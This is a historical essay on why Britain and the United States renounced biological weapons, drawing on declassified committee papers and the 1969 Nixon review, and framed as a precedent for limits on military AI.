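# Why States Renounced Biological Weapons, and What That Predicts for Military AI

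## Biological weapons, the ban on them, and four explanations for giving them up

A biological weapon is a living organism, such as a bacterium or a virus, used to cause disease in people, animals or crops. Here, an offensive programme means work meant to produce usable weapons, as opposed to vaccines, detectors and other defences, and renunciation means a government's decision to end its offensive programme, whether or not it announces this. Several of the major powers of the twentieth century worked on biological weapons, and most of them later stopped. Britain ended its offensive work in the 1950s. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons for the United States in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning them, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme.

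States rarely give up a whole class of weapons, and people who want limits on military uses of artificial intelligence often cite biological weapons as a sign that it can happen again. How far the precedent applies to AI depends on why states gave up biological weapons, and scholars disagree about that. They offer roughly four explanations: public stigma, advocacy by scientists, the weapons' low military value, and strategic calculation.

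### Organisms, poisons and toxins

Chemical weapons are poisons that injure by direct chemical action, and the fastest, the nerve gases, can disable a soldier within minutes. A biological agent has to multiply inside the body before it does harm, so the victim usually feels nothing for a day or more, and with some diseases for weeks. Troops infected in the morning would still be able to fight that afternoon.

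This delay is one of several drawbacks that the political scientist Koblentz (2004) lists in *Pathogens as Weapons*, along with dependence on the weather, the risk of infecting one's own side and the prospect of lasting contamination. He adds that careful planning could offset most of them, so the military case against these weapons is strong but not conclusive. The delay also has a use. *What are Biological Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, warns that investigators would struggle to tell an attack from a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident. This ambiguity makes the weapons attractive to a secret service, even though it is a handicap for a general.

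Toxins fall between biological and chemical weapons. A toxin is a poison that a living thing makes, but it is not alive, so it cannot multiply in the body or pass from one person to another. Its effects resemble those of a chemical weapon. Many official definitions, including UNODA's, count toxins as biological weapons. Governments have not always done so, and the United States decided about toxins separately, after it had given up living agents.

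Two treaties now cover toxins. Vignati and Romero Cantú, in a presentation for the organisation that administers the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, name ricin and saxitoxin as the two toxins on that treaty's control lists. Julian Perry Robinson, an arms control scholar quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Lost in the Gap*, thought the overlap had weakened protection, because the people running each treaty could leave toxins to those running the other.

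### What the two treaties forbid

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 forbids the use of poison gas in war and extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it does not forbid having the weapons. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969), written while the US government was reviewing its policy, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson explained that research, development, testing and production all remained lawful.

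Even the ban on use had conditions. The parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves", and Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this wording makes the Protocol work like a contract. If one party breaks it, the victim may retaliate in kind, and no party has obligations to an enemy that never joined, or to a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments attached reservations to make sure of this. *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Edwards, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2022) calls the result a "no-first use" agreement. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used biological weapons against China during the Second World War. The United States did not ratify for fifty years.

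A state could therefore comply fully with the Protocol and still build a stockpile, as long as it meant the stockpile for retaliation. Strategists call this in-kind deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to respond with the same type of weapon. Britain and the United States both justified wartime programmes this way, so anyone who wanted them to stop had to address this argument.

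The 1972 Convention bans the weapons themselves. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological or toxin weapons. They must destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes, and may not help anyone else get them. A violation by one party does not release the others, so states lose the old right to hold weapons for retaliation. Defensive work remains legal. The Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Membership reached 190 states in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

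The Convention has no inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can do little more than consult that party or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Paxton and Yassif (2024) point out that it is very hard to know what any country is doing, both because of this gap and because biology is dual-use (the same laboratories and methods serve civilian and military purposes).

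### How many programmes there were, and how large

In the best recent count, *Is a Biological Weapons Arms Race on the Horizon?* (Cross and Carus, 2025) finds that only about two dozen countries have organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. The number of offensive programmes running at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. That was a little after the Convention entered into force, which counts against crediting the treaty alone with the decline.

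These programmes typically employed fewer than a hundred people, did not last long and never had an effective weapon. The Soviet programme was the exception: it employed tens of thousands and lasted more than six decades. As far as anyone knows, only the Soviet Union and the United States developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale, and only Japan has used the weapons on a large scale in war.

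A government that closes a laboratory with eighty staff and no working weapon has given up very little, so most of the two dozen cases test the explanations only weakly. The American decision is the strongest test, because the United States had a capability worth keeping. The evidence is also uneven. Cross and Carus stress that in most cases outsiders don't know why a programme began, let alone why it ended; only the United States and Egypt ever admitted to a programme while it was running. Foreign intelligence is a poor substitute, since Western agencies exaggerated Germany's programme in the Second World War, seem to have had no idea how large Japan's was, and badly underestimated the Soviet one.

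### Four explanations

In 1969 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, published *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use*, a report by fourteen scientific experts from as many countries. The report, including Thant's foreword, contains early versions of every explanation that scholars have offered since. Thant wrote that the world regarded these weapons "with universal horror" and worried that almost any country, however small or poor, could make them cheaply and in secret. The experts warned that large-scale use could rebound on the country that started it. They were scientists addressing governments, and they hoped that "an aroused public" would demand action. Horror, cheapness, unpredictability and expert pressure were all present in 1969, so the presence of any one of them is little evidence that it led states to give up the weapons. To tell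 the explanations apart, we need each one to imply something that the others do not.

Stigma is moral revulsion widespread enough to make having or using a weapon politically damaging. Some scholars prefer the word "taboo". *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (Bentley, 2023) traces it to the fact that disease is disgusting, invisible and able to spread, and that it invades the body, so the victim cannot run from it. People also think of disease as an indiscriminate weapon, which shapes opinion even though it is not always accurate (anthrax does not pass from person to person). If revulsion drove the decisions, a government should keep its programme while the public pays no attention and drop it once newspapers and legislators take an interest. It should also give up other weapons that people revile equally, most obviously poison gas, which the Geneva Protocol condemned together with germs.

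Bentley complicates this last test by arguing that the taboos on biological and chemical weapons may differ, and that writers have too often lumped them together. If she is right, a state that gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones might still have acted out of revulsion, provided that biological weapons caused more of it. A defender of the stigma explanation would then need evidence from the time that people felt this difference. Inferring it from what governments later did would make the explanation impossible to refute.

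Cross and Carus attribute renunciation mainly to low military utility, meaning that the weapon adds little to the forces a state already has, given the alternatives. They write that states are "more than willing" to outlaw weapons that seem useless, particularly when doing so improves their diplomatic standing. On this account the norm is real but secondary, because states can easily keep a promise to give up weapons they have little use for. If this explanation is right, programmes would be expected to shrink through budget cuts, with no announcement and little resistance from the officers who would have had to fight with the weapons. Governments would also be expected to keep weapons that work, however revolting. A weapon can lose its value without changing if better alternatives appear. Cross and Carus note that Britain, France and the United States all dropped biological weapons and relied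 on nuclear ones for deterrence.

Part of their evidence for low utility is that states have almost never used biological weapons, which they take to mean that states saw no value in them. That inference is shaky, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and hardly anyone concludes that nuclear weapons are useless. Better evidence would come from before states decided to give up biological weapons: what military staffs wrote about them, how field trials went, and which budget lines the services fought to protect.

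The advocacy explanation credits scientists such as Meselson, who knew what the weapons could do and tried to persuade officials to give them up. If their efforts mattered, states should have renounced the weapons where critics had a seat on an advisory committee or a friend in the right office, and not where equally determined critics had neither. But scientific advisers also pushed governments to start programmes. Cross and Carus name Frederick Banting, the co-discoverer of insulin, in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain, among others. These advisers rarely had a worked-out military rationale; they saw that such weapons might be possible and left the purpose for later. A fair test of the advocacy explanation has to count them too.

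Strategic calculation means giving up a weapon because doing so serves the state's wider interests, for example by discouraging weaker states from acquiring it. A nuclear power has an enormous and expensive advantage over most of its rivals. Biological weapons threaten to erode that advantage because they can kill on a mass scale but are cheap, as Thant noted, and small countries can make them in small laboratories. A nuclear power loses little by renouncing them and gains a good deal if everyone else does the same. If this explanation is right, the states with better weapons should quit first and then press the others to follow.

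This explanation resembles low utility, since both lead us to expect that nuclear powers will renounce the weapons first. The two differ in what the state believes about the weapon in other hands. A government has an excellent reason to campaign for a treaty if it fears biological weapons in the arsenals of weaker states, but no strong reason, beyond the credit it earns, if it thinks they are useless to everybody. Cross and Carus cite research that undercuts the notion of a "poor man's nuclear bomb", finding that states do not treat biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones. That finding helps us judge whether the calculation was sound, but to learn whether officials made it, we have to look at the memoranda they wrote.

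### Agenda, decision and durability

Much of the disagreement over these cases comes from treating three questions as one: why a government took up the issue, why it decided as it did, and why the decision lasted. The causes can differ at each stage.

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, went through the first two stages with poison gas in 1920. Britain raised the subject, and the League's Council consulted a commission of military officers. As Zanders tells it, the officers answered that gas was cruel, though no crueller than some other methods if armies used it only against combatants, and that limiting production in peacetime would not prevent use in war. France argued that the Council could go no further than existing law, but the press knew that gas was on the agenda, and the French conceded that the Council could not stay silent. The Council condemned the use of gas and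 sent the question of controlling production back to the same commission. Public opinion had forced a discussion, but the officers' doubts kept the Council from adopting any real restriction.

The US decision in 1969 shows a similar gap between what prompted a policy review and what may have decided its outcome. A government review paper from that November, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists four developments behind the issue: a series of incidents in testing, transporting and storing the weapons, the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, new arms control proposals abroad, and moves in Congress to impose restrictions. None of them concerns the military value of biological weapons. A SIPRI study from the early 1970s likewise linked rising public concern to the congressional hearings, and linked the renunciation to a policy review the president had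 ordered. These accounts suggest that publicity helped bring about the review, but explaining its outcome requires examining the arguments made inside it, which could have been about something else.

It is harder to study why renunciation lasted than why states chose it, because the evidence is mostly things that did not happen. A state that gave up biological weapons only because they had little use could presumably change its mind easily if new science made them useful. Stigma might matter little to the original choice but a great deal later, once diplomats can cite a treaty. James Leonard, an American diplomat of the period, described the Convention as a way to get the taboo "on the books". In the early 1990s, Moscow admitted that it had run a programme in violation of the treaty, and the United States did not restart its own. Bentley takes this as evidence of the taboo's strength, but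 a government that had simply concluded the weapons were of no use to it would have done the same.

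## Britain ends offensive work in the 1950s

Britain was the first Cold War power to voluntarily stop work on biological weapons. In the late 1940s its government gave them the same priority as the atomic bomb, but by the later 1950s it had given up trying to build them. It told neither Parliament nor the public for about ten years. Most of what historians know about this comes from declassified committee papers that Brian Balmer, who studies science policy at University College London, examined for *Britain and Biological Warfare* (2001).

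### Level with the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, scientists at Porton Down, the military research establishment on Salisbury Plain, produced an anthrax bomb and five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax, meant for Germany's livestock. Britain never used either. Soon after the war the Defence Committee, a group of senior ministers, decided that the research should continue in peacetime. *Biological Warfare Intelligence*, a government paper from the following year, justified the research by the role such weapons might play in a future war, and listed defensive measures for both civilians and troops among the programme's main aims.

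*Biological Weapons Testing at Porton Down* (Duxbury, 2023) describes the committees that ran the work. The Biological Research Advisory Board gave the Ministry of Supply scientific advice. A subcommittee under the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, handled the military side, and the Defence Research Policy Committee drew up the objectives for research and development. Balmer argues that scientific advice shaped these bodies' decisions more than intelligence reports did.

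Immediately after the war, the Royal Air Force's planners, the Air Staff, gave the programme a concrete goal by asking for a biological bomb for use against people, to be in operation by 1955. By April 1947 the committees were describing it as a strategic weapon, which then meant one for attacking an enemy's homeland. In *Project Red Admiral*, a chapter named after the bomb's codename, Balmer links the programme's growth to this request, to fear of a similar attack on Britain, and to the Chiefs of Staff's general readiness to use weapons of mass destruction. Officials justified the programme as "offence for defence", meaning that Britain needed to work on attack to protect itself.

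In 1947 the Treasury allowed the Chiefs of Staff to test biological agents at sea. Porton's scientists ran five series of trials between 1948 and 1955, one off Antigua, two in the Bahamas and two off Scotland. They exposed thousands of animals to the agents of anthrax, plague and other diseases. Duxbury ranks Britain's tests of this period among the largest any country has carried out.

### How the bomb lapsed

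The bomb never entered service. A reviewer of *Britain and Biological Warfare* in the *Journal of Military and Veterans' Health* identifies repeated delays in approval, policy vacuums and shortages of money as the themes of the story. The work had top priority on paper, but this evidently didn't bring in enough microbiologists. The committees were discussing the lack of scientists as early as January 1947, and recruitment remained a problem for years.

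Meanwhile Britain acquired nuclear weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, the RAF received its first atomic bombs late in 1953, and in 1954 the Cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. The Air Staff had asked for a biological weapon by 1955 to use against an enemy's homeland. Before that deadline it had atomic bombs, which were far more powerful and worked immediately.

Britain's biological warfare work was defensive after October 1956. According to the committee papers, the government issued a new directive on biological warfare policy in February 1953, and the Defence Research Policy Committee reviewed all defence research in March 1954 and again in January 1956. The last sea trials took place in 1955. In October 1956 the committee's staff were considering a note from their air section on offensive biological weapons.

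The timing suggests that nuclear weapons displaced biological ones, but they can't explain everything. The programme was already struggling with staff shortages years before Britain had a nuclear weapon. Three of the five series of sea trials took place after Britain's first atomic test, as the programme continued for a while because it was already under way.

The programme was already struggling with staff shortages years before Britain had a nuclear weapon. Momentum kept it going for a while, and three of its five series of sea trials took place after the country's first atomic test.

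Britain seems to have drifted out of offensive biological work without a clear decision to renounce the weapons, and Balmer titles his chapter on these years "The Drift of Biological Weapons Policy". A comparison with poison gas supports him. In 1956 ministers explicitly decided to abandon offensive chemical weapons, but they seem not to have needed such a decision for biological ones, because nobody was pressing urgently for the bomb and no new trials followed those at sea. Porton could also stay open, with the same scientists studying the same diseases for defensive purposes. The "offence for defence" formula had always made offensive and defensive work hard to tell apart.

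In 1963 ministers reversed the 1956 decision to give up chemical weapons, although they never fully carried out the reversal. They did not revive the biological bomb, even though a programme that has merely lapsed should be easy to restart. This is some of the better evidence that they saw little use for the bomb, since they were willing to reconsider weapons that people found repugnant.

### No campaign and no announcement

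Public pressure can't explain the end of the British programme, because the public hardly knew it existed. The outside protest Duxbury records from the time came from anti-vivisection societies, which had heard about the coming trials and objected to the treatment of the animals. A minister replied that Porton followed the Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876.

The scientists inside the programme defended their work rather than campaigning against it. Balmer (2002), in *Killing 'Without the Distressing Preliminaries'*, finds that they justified it as humane, defensive and no different from medical research. He thinks they made these arguments mostly to one another.

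Open criticism came in the 1960s. In 1962 a Porton scientist, Geoffrey Bacon, died of plague, and Porton let journalists in. The Committee of 100, a British anti-nuclear protest group, attacked the secrecy around Porton's work in its pamphlet *Conspiracy of Silence*. When Porton opened to the press again in 1968, *Britain's Horror Factory at Porton Down* (Bolchover 1968), published in the newspaper *Socialist Worker*, called this the ministry's standard reaction to bad publicity. By 1968 the offensive work had been over for about a decade.

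The government admitted only gradually, in replies to MPs, that it had stopped offensive work. In June 1967 the defence secretary, Denis Healey, said that the research was for assessing the threat and developing defences, but he refused to disclose its scale, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. On 1 May 1968 he went further, answering, "We neither develop nor produce bacteriological weapons" (Hansard 1968). After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, an MP asked whether Britain would scrap its stock as well. John Morris, a defence minister, replied that it had none (Hansard 1969).

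No treaty required Britain to end its offensive work, since the Geneva Protocol banned only use. Of the four explanations, low military utility fits best, because money and interest dwindled without any announcement. But the utility was low compared with that of the atomic bomb. In 1947 the Air Staff had wanted a biological weapon enough to set a target date for it.

### France and Canada

France and Canada make looser comparisons, because the evidence on how their programmes ended is thin. Both have chapters in *Deadly Cultures* (2006), a collection on programmes since 1945. Joshi (2007) notes in a review that its contributors mostly wrote about their own countries from primary sources. France resumed work after the war and seems to have let it run down in the 1960s, at about the time it was building a nuclear force, which looks like the British case. In 1972 it banned the weapons by domestic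 law but refused to sign the Convention because it lacked verification, and it joined only in 1984. Canada had no nuclear weapons of its own to rely on instead, but it had worked as a partner of Britain and the United States. In 1970 it told the disarmament negotiators in Geneva that it had no biological weapons and would not acquire any. Its case suggests that a small partner may stop mainly because its larger allies have.

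### The British proposal of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and governments began to look for the next subject for disarmament talks. That day Fred Mulley, the Foreign Office minister responsible for disarmament, told the Commons that chemical and biological weapons should be a priority for the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating body in Geneva (Hansard). On 6 August the British delegation submitted a working paper there proposing a new treaty on biological weapons alone, to supplement the Geneva Protocol.

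SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) reprints the paper. The British delegation argued that the Protocol left states free to manufacture the weapons, that the word "bacteriological" did not cover every microbe, and that a ban on use "in war" might not apply to fighting that was not legally a war. It wanted to ban using the weapons in any circumstances, producing them for hostile purposes, and doing research aimed at such production. States would also have to destroy their stocks.

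Why leave chemical weapons out? Tear gas was one obstacle, since police forces used it and governments disagreed about whether the Protocol covered it. The larger one was military. Armies had used gas on a large scale, and some states thought they must be ready to use it again, partly because they feared that others would use it on them. The delegation saw no such attachment to biological weapons. Nobody had ever established their use in war, it claimed, and people regarded them with "even greater abhorrence" than gas. (The claim about use was wrong, since Japan had used them in China.)

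The British implied that biological weapons were easier to ban because armies had little use for them. They never called the weapons useless, but said that states would not yet give up gas. Others made the cruder argument that biological weapons could be banned first because nobody had developed the hardware to deliver them. A correspondent at the International Institute for Peace and Conflict Research (1968), as SIPRI then called itself, told Meselson in a December 1968 letter that this was wrong and "in any case invalid". The United States had certainly developed such hardware.

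British ministers also argued that biological weapons were dangerous, even though Britain did not want them for itself. Lord Shepherd told the House of Lords in July 1969 that separate treatment offered the best chance of progress, but also that there was perhaps a greater need to deal with biological weapons because of the consequences of using them. This makes sense if the danger lay in what other countries might do with them, and the 1968 paper hints at that concern. In it, the delegation warned that suitable organisms could be produced quickly and cheaply, and that fear of their use would "intensify indefinitely" if governments did nothing. It also suggested that the treaty should take effect only once the ten or twelve states most advanced in microbiology had ratified it. The proposal therefore involved some strategic calculation, even if little had gone into letting the programme lapse.

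Mulley's view of deterrence fits this too. He told the committee that fear of retaliation, more than respect for the Protocol, had probably kept Hitler from using gas. A minister who believed that would be unlikely to give up biological retaliation unless he thought Britain could deter a biological attack in some other way, and by 1968 it had nuclear weapons to do so.

By this time Britain had nothing to lose by giving up the weapons, but the Ministry of Defence still strongly opposed Mulley's initiative, according to the letter to Meselson. Its writer guessed that the ministry disliked the pressure that talks in Geneva would put on American policy.

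Other governments responded coolly to the British proposal. The Soviet delegate objected that the British were reopening settled questions and might destroy the Protocol without replacing it. Sweden wanted to keep biological and chemical weapons together. The American delegate suggested a working group on verification, though the British themselves had conceded that verification in the usual sense was impossible. They said any system thorough enough to work would be unacceptably intrusive and would still miss things.

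Mulley tabled a full draft treaty, reproduced in the online chronology CBW Events, on 10 July 1969. Parties would promise "never in any circumstances" to use biological methods of warfare, and would have three months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful purposes. A party that believed itself under biological attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, while complaints about secret production would go to the Security Council. The draft covered agents that cause disease by infection, which left out toxins, and it committed the parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. According to Hansard, when an MP asked whether action could be taken before a complaint, Mulley replied that no prior inspection could guarantee that nobody was making the weapons.

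The British paper of 1968 included a promise to support action against any state that used the weapons. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces the Convention's article on helping victims to that promise, although the clause was dropped from the draft at one point and restored only near the end. The Convention was a long way off in July 1969. A week before Mulley tabled his draft, the American ambassador in Geneva said his government was still not sure it wanted a separate treaty on biological weapons.

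## The United States renounces biological weapons in 1969

The American ambassador had no clear answer to the British proposal in July 1969 because his government was still deciding its own policy. Five weeks earlier Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had ordered the first full review of chemical and biological weapons policy in more than fifteen years. By the end of November Nixon had renounced biological weapons, even though the United States had a tested arsenal and a factory to supply it. The government has since declassified many of the officials' memoranda, minutes and notes of telephone calls, so this renunciation is much easier to follow than Britain's.

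### The arsenal and the doctrine

The American programme began in 1942. In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked Washington for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use if Hitler attacked Britain with biological weapons. The United States built a huge plant in Indiana, but it was not yet ready when the war ended. Work continued in peacetime at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and in 1953 the government built a new production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker recounts this history in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a book by Ed Regis. By the late 1960s, he writes, the Army's stockpile included the lethal bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, three agents meant to make people ill without killing them, and two toxins.

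Tucker calls this a large arsenal, but the officers responsible for it described small stocks. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that they came to pounds rather than tons, and an admiral on the Joint Staff said there was no militarily significant quantity of the lethal agents. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, puts the anthrax at a little over 200 pounds. Only the stocks of crop disease agents were larger. The agents decayed in storage, and replacing the wheat rust alone took sixteen tons a year. The United States would therefore mostly be giving up the ability to make these weapons, including a plant that Wheeler said could be in production within thirty days.

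The rules for using biological weapons were vague. In *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified documents with his own comments, Mauroni (2014) notes that President Eisenhower had changed national policy so that the United States could consider using chemical and biological weapons in a general war if the president approved. By 1969 the country had renounced striking first with lethal biological weapons but kept that option for incapacitating ones. That October, Kissinger's staff complained in the *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* that there was no "comprehensive or coherent national policy." The State Department later published the paper, which is a useful short guide to how officials saw the problem.

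### The public incidents of 1968 and 1969

In March 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong, and thousands of sheep died on nearby grazing land. Tucker puts the number at 3,000, and other accounts at more than 6,000. The Army at first would not admit that it had tested anything, then blamed another cause, and finally agreed to pay compensation without accepting responsibility.

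On 4 February 1969 the NBC programme *First Tuesday* broadcast a documentary that covered the dead sheep and the Army's practice of dumping old munitions at sea. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, watched it with his wife. She asked him what he knew about the subject, and he admitted that he knew nothing. He spent much of the year putting questions to the Pentagon, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also held hearings. In July a nerve agent leak exposed American soldiers on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American administration. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story ten days later. The Japanese government had not known that the weapons were there.

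American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which many governments thought violated the Geneva Protocol.

Congress responded with an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire sponsored the amendment, which in its final form, Mauroni explains, required the Pentagon to report twice a year on its chemical and biological work. It also barred funding for testing lethal agents in the open air in the United States or moving them around the country, unless the Pentagon certified that national security required it. The services could not buy any new delivery system designed for such agents. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, announced on 9 August that he agreed with the amendment's goals.

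Chemical weapons caused all of these scandals. Nerve gas killed the sheep and leaked on Okinawa, and tear gas and herbicides are chemicals too. If public anger had determined which weapons Nixon gave up, chemical weapons should have gone first, yet he gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones. The press, Congress and the government used a single label, "CBW", for both, so anger about chemical weapons spread to biological ones. Laird saw this early and wanted to stop it, so he told his officials in a staff meeting that summer to drop the label.

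### The review, April to October

Laird had prompted the review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Kissinger that he was increasingly worried about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and how the public saw them. He wanted the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, to consider them soon. Kissinger agreed, and on 23 May he recommended a study to Nixon, citing the uncertainty of existing policy and growing public concern. Mauroni, who thinks the weapons had value as deterrents, calls the reason for the review "largely political".

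Kissinger issued the order, National Security Study Memorandum 59, on 28 May. He asked how serious the foreign threat was, when the United States might use the weapons, what research it needed and what position it should take on arms control. An interdepartmental group under Ronald Spiers of the State Department had until 5 September to reply.

In the summer of 1969, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. The scientists argued that the weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, which made them a poor choice for a country with nuclear weapons.

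The Pentagon produced two papers that contradicted each other. The Joint Chiefs wanted to expand the chemical programme and keep the biological one. They argued that the Soviet Union was probably working on both and that the United States should be able to respond in kind without using nuclear weapons. The Office of Systems Analysis, whose civilian analysts advised the secretary, largely followed the scientists and recommended only the research needed for defence. Laird withdrew the Chiefs' paper. The Pentagon submitted its contribution to the review late, and Kissinger had to move the deadline to 5 October, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an annotated list of the review's documents. On 17 October Wheeler restated the Chiefs' views to Laird. They opposed any promise not to use the weapons first and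 wanted vigorous research for attack and defence.

By then the group had narrowed the biological question to four options: keep a full capability, keep only incapacitating weapons, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs preferred the last.

On 30 October Kissinger chaired a ninety-minute meeting of senior officials to prepare the question for the Council. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy spoke for the Chiefs, and Kissinger kept asking him what the weapons were for. He asked why the United States would need them if it was going to use nuclear weapons anyway. Vannoy answered that it would depend on the degree of destruction wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe would reliably stop at the border with the East.

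Vannoy had two better arguments. If the superpowers ever agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Biological weapons might also be useful in attacking an island, for example, because they could give the defenders a fever that lasted a week or ten days, which no American chemical weapon could do. Vannoy conceded that some people would die, possibly children and the elderly. Spiers thought there was a consensus for research only.

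The officials had more trouble defining defensive research. Vannoy said nobody could test a defence without the offensive weapon to test it against. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, drew the line at engineering development, the stage that makes quick production possible. Kissinger's notes for the meeting, the *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, included the reassurance that with a research base, and with the existing plant in readiness, the United States "could move quickly" to produce agents for offensive use. At this stage his staff had in mind a renunciation that the country could reverse.

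### Wheeler's case and his retreat

The National Security Council met on 18 November. Nixon opened by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and one "about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had come prepared to say that the intelligence agencies knew very little about Soviet capabilities or intentions.

Wheeler, the first to speak for the weapons, said their main value was deterrence. If deterrence failed and an enemy attacked with disease, a country without biological weapons would have to respond with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, which could lead to escalation. The American programme was the only one in the free world. It cost about $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and four-fifths of it was research, development and testing. If the government closed Pine Bluff, reopening the plant would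 take two to three years. Since nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had, the Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile and the option to produce more.

This was again an argument for in-kind deterrence, and it is stronger than its treatment at the meeting suggests. Mauroni thinks the common reply, that a nuclear power does not need biological weapons, misses the point because he doubts a president would start a nuclear war over some troops falling ill. The October summary by Kissinger's staff partly answers this objection. A biological attack might go unrecognised for some time, preparing a counterattack would take longer still, and the enemy's population would then have to fall ill. The staff doubted that such a slow response could achieve any military objective, and if nobody could identify the attacker, there would be no one to retaliate against.

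Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, made the same point to the Council. He guessed that the disease would take two weeks to appear and that striking back would take two more. He thought it would be better to respond with chemical weapons than with nuclear ones, so the chemical stockpile already provided the middle step that Wheeler feared losing.

Nixon then asked whether the British draft treaty would allow research for defence. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, thought its language was flexible enough. Wheeler gave way and asked only for a minimal defensive research programme, saying, "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]." This was close to what Kissinger had already recommended to Nixon.

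The minutes are condensed notes by an unnamed writer, so there may have been more of a struggle than they show. Still, Wheeler's retreat is easy to understand, since he had no allies in the room and Laird, his civilian superior, was against him. Laird told the meeting that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them but continue research and immunisation. He had told Kissinger by telephone the night before that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research.

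The Chiefs also wanted to protect chemical weapons. Laird warned the Council that they were "falling into a bad trap" by treating biological and chemical weapons together, because opponents of germ warfare ended up attacking chemical weapons too, which he thought were necessary. Wheeler had spent most of his opening statement on chemical weapons. Once he knew that defensive research was safe, holding out for the biological stockpile would only have made it harder to defend the chemical weapons.

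### The announcement and the secret order

Much of the rest of the meeting was about publicity. Laird complained that the study had no plan for handling Congress and the press. DuBridge had already written to Kissinger in October that a decision to stop would need wide publicity to overcome the public's scepticism and cynicism about the government's record. Nixon wanted a positive statement that would show "the right leadership" while keeping national security in mind. He also suggested moving some of the research to the health department, which he said "relaxes the scientists" and would still let the government get all the information it needed.

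On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce lethal biological weapons and every other method of biological warfare, limit its research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and dispose of its stocks. The United States also endorsed the aims of the British draft treaty. The reason Nixon gave was that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. Wampler reports that the next day Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on this and other achievements, to make the point that Lyndon Johnson could not have managed them.

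The secret order that put the policy into effect, since published as the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), has the same date. It mostly matches the public statement but adds one clause. Under that clause, the limit to defensive research did not rule out studying "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that officials needed to understand to plan defences. Vannoy and McRae had argued about this in October. The clause is reasonable, since a vaccine programme has to know what it is defending against, but it left officials to judge in secret how much offensive work that required.

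The government destroyed the Army's stocks over the next three years, and Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research. But the Central Intelligence Agency violated Nixon's order by keeping a small collection of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, and this came out only in Senate hearings in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations probably encouraged the Soviet programme.

### What the field trials had shown

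Officials said, in public and in secret, that the United States renounced biological weapons because they had little military value. But the Army had spent years testing the weapons, and the tests had gone well. In 1964, in the Shady Grove series, the military carried out twenty night-time trials over the Pacific, targeting caged monkeys on tugboats. Tucker concludes from these trials that a biological attack on the population of an entire city was feasible. He adds that the agents behaved fairly predictably across a wide range of conditions, and that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have caused a global epidemic. He therefore regards Nixon's public reasons as "demonstrably false".

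Tucker is right about the epidemics as far as the American arsenal is concerned, though Nixon was describing biological weapons in general. It is less clear that the officials were pretending. DuBridge told the president in a closed meeting that nobody knew how the diseases would spread and that he was unsure about epidemics. Kissinger's staff called the weapons unreliable and uncontrollable in a top-secret paper, where they had no reason to misstate their views. They may have given too little weight to the Army's results, or they may have thought that tests on monkeys at sea were a poor guide to the effects on a human population. McRae mentioned the "uncertain human response" at the October meeting.

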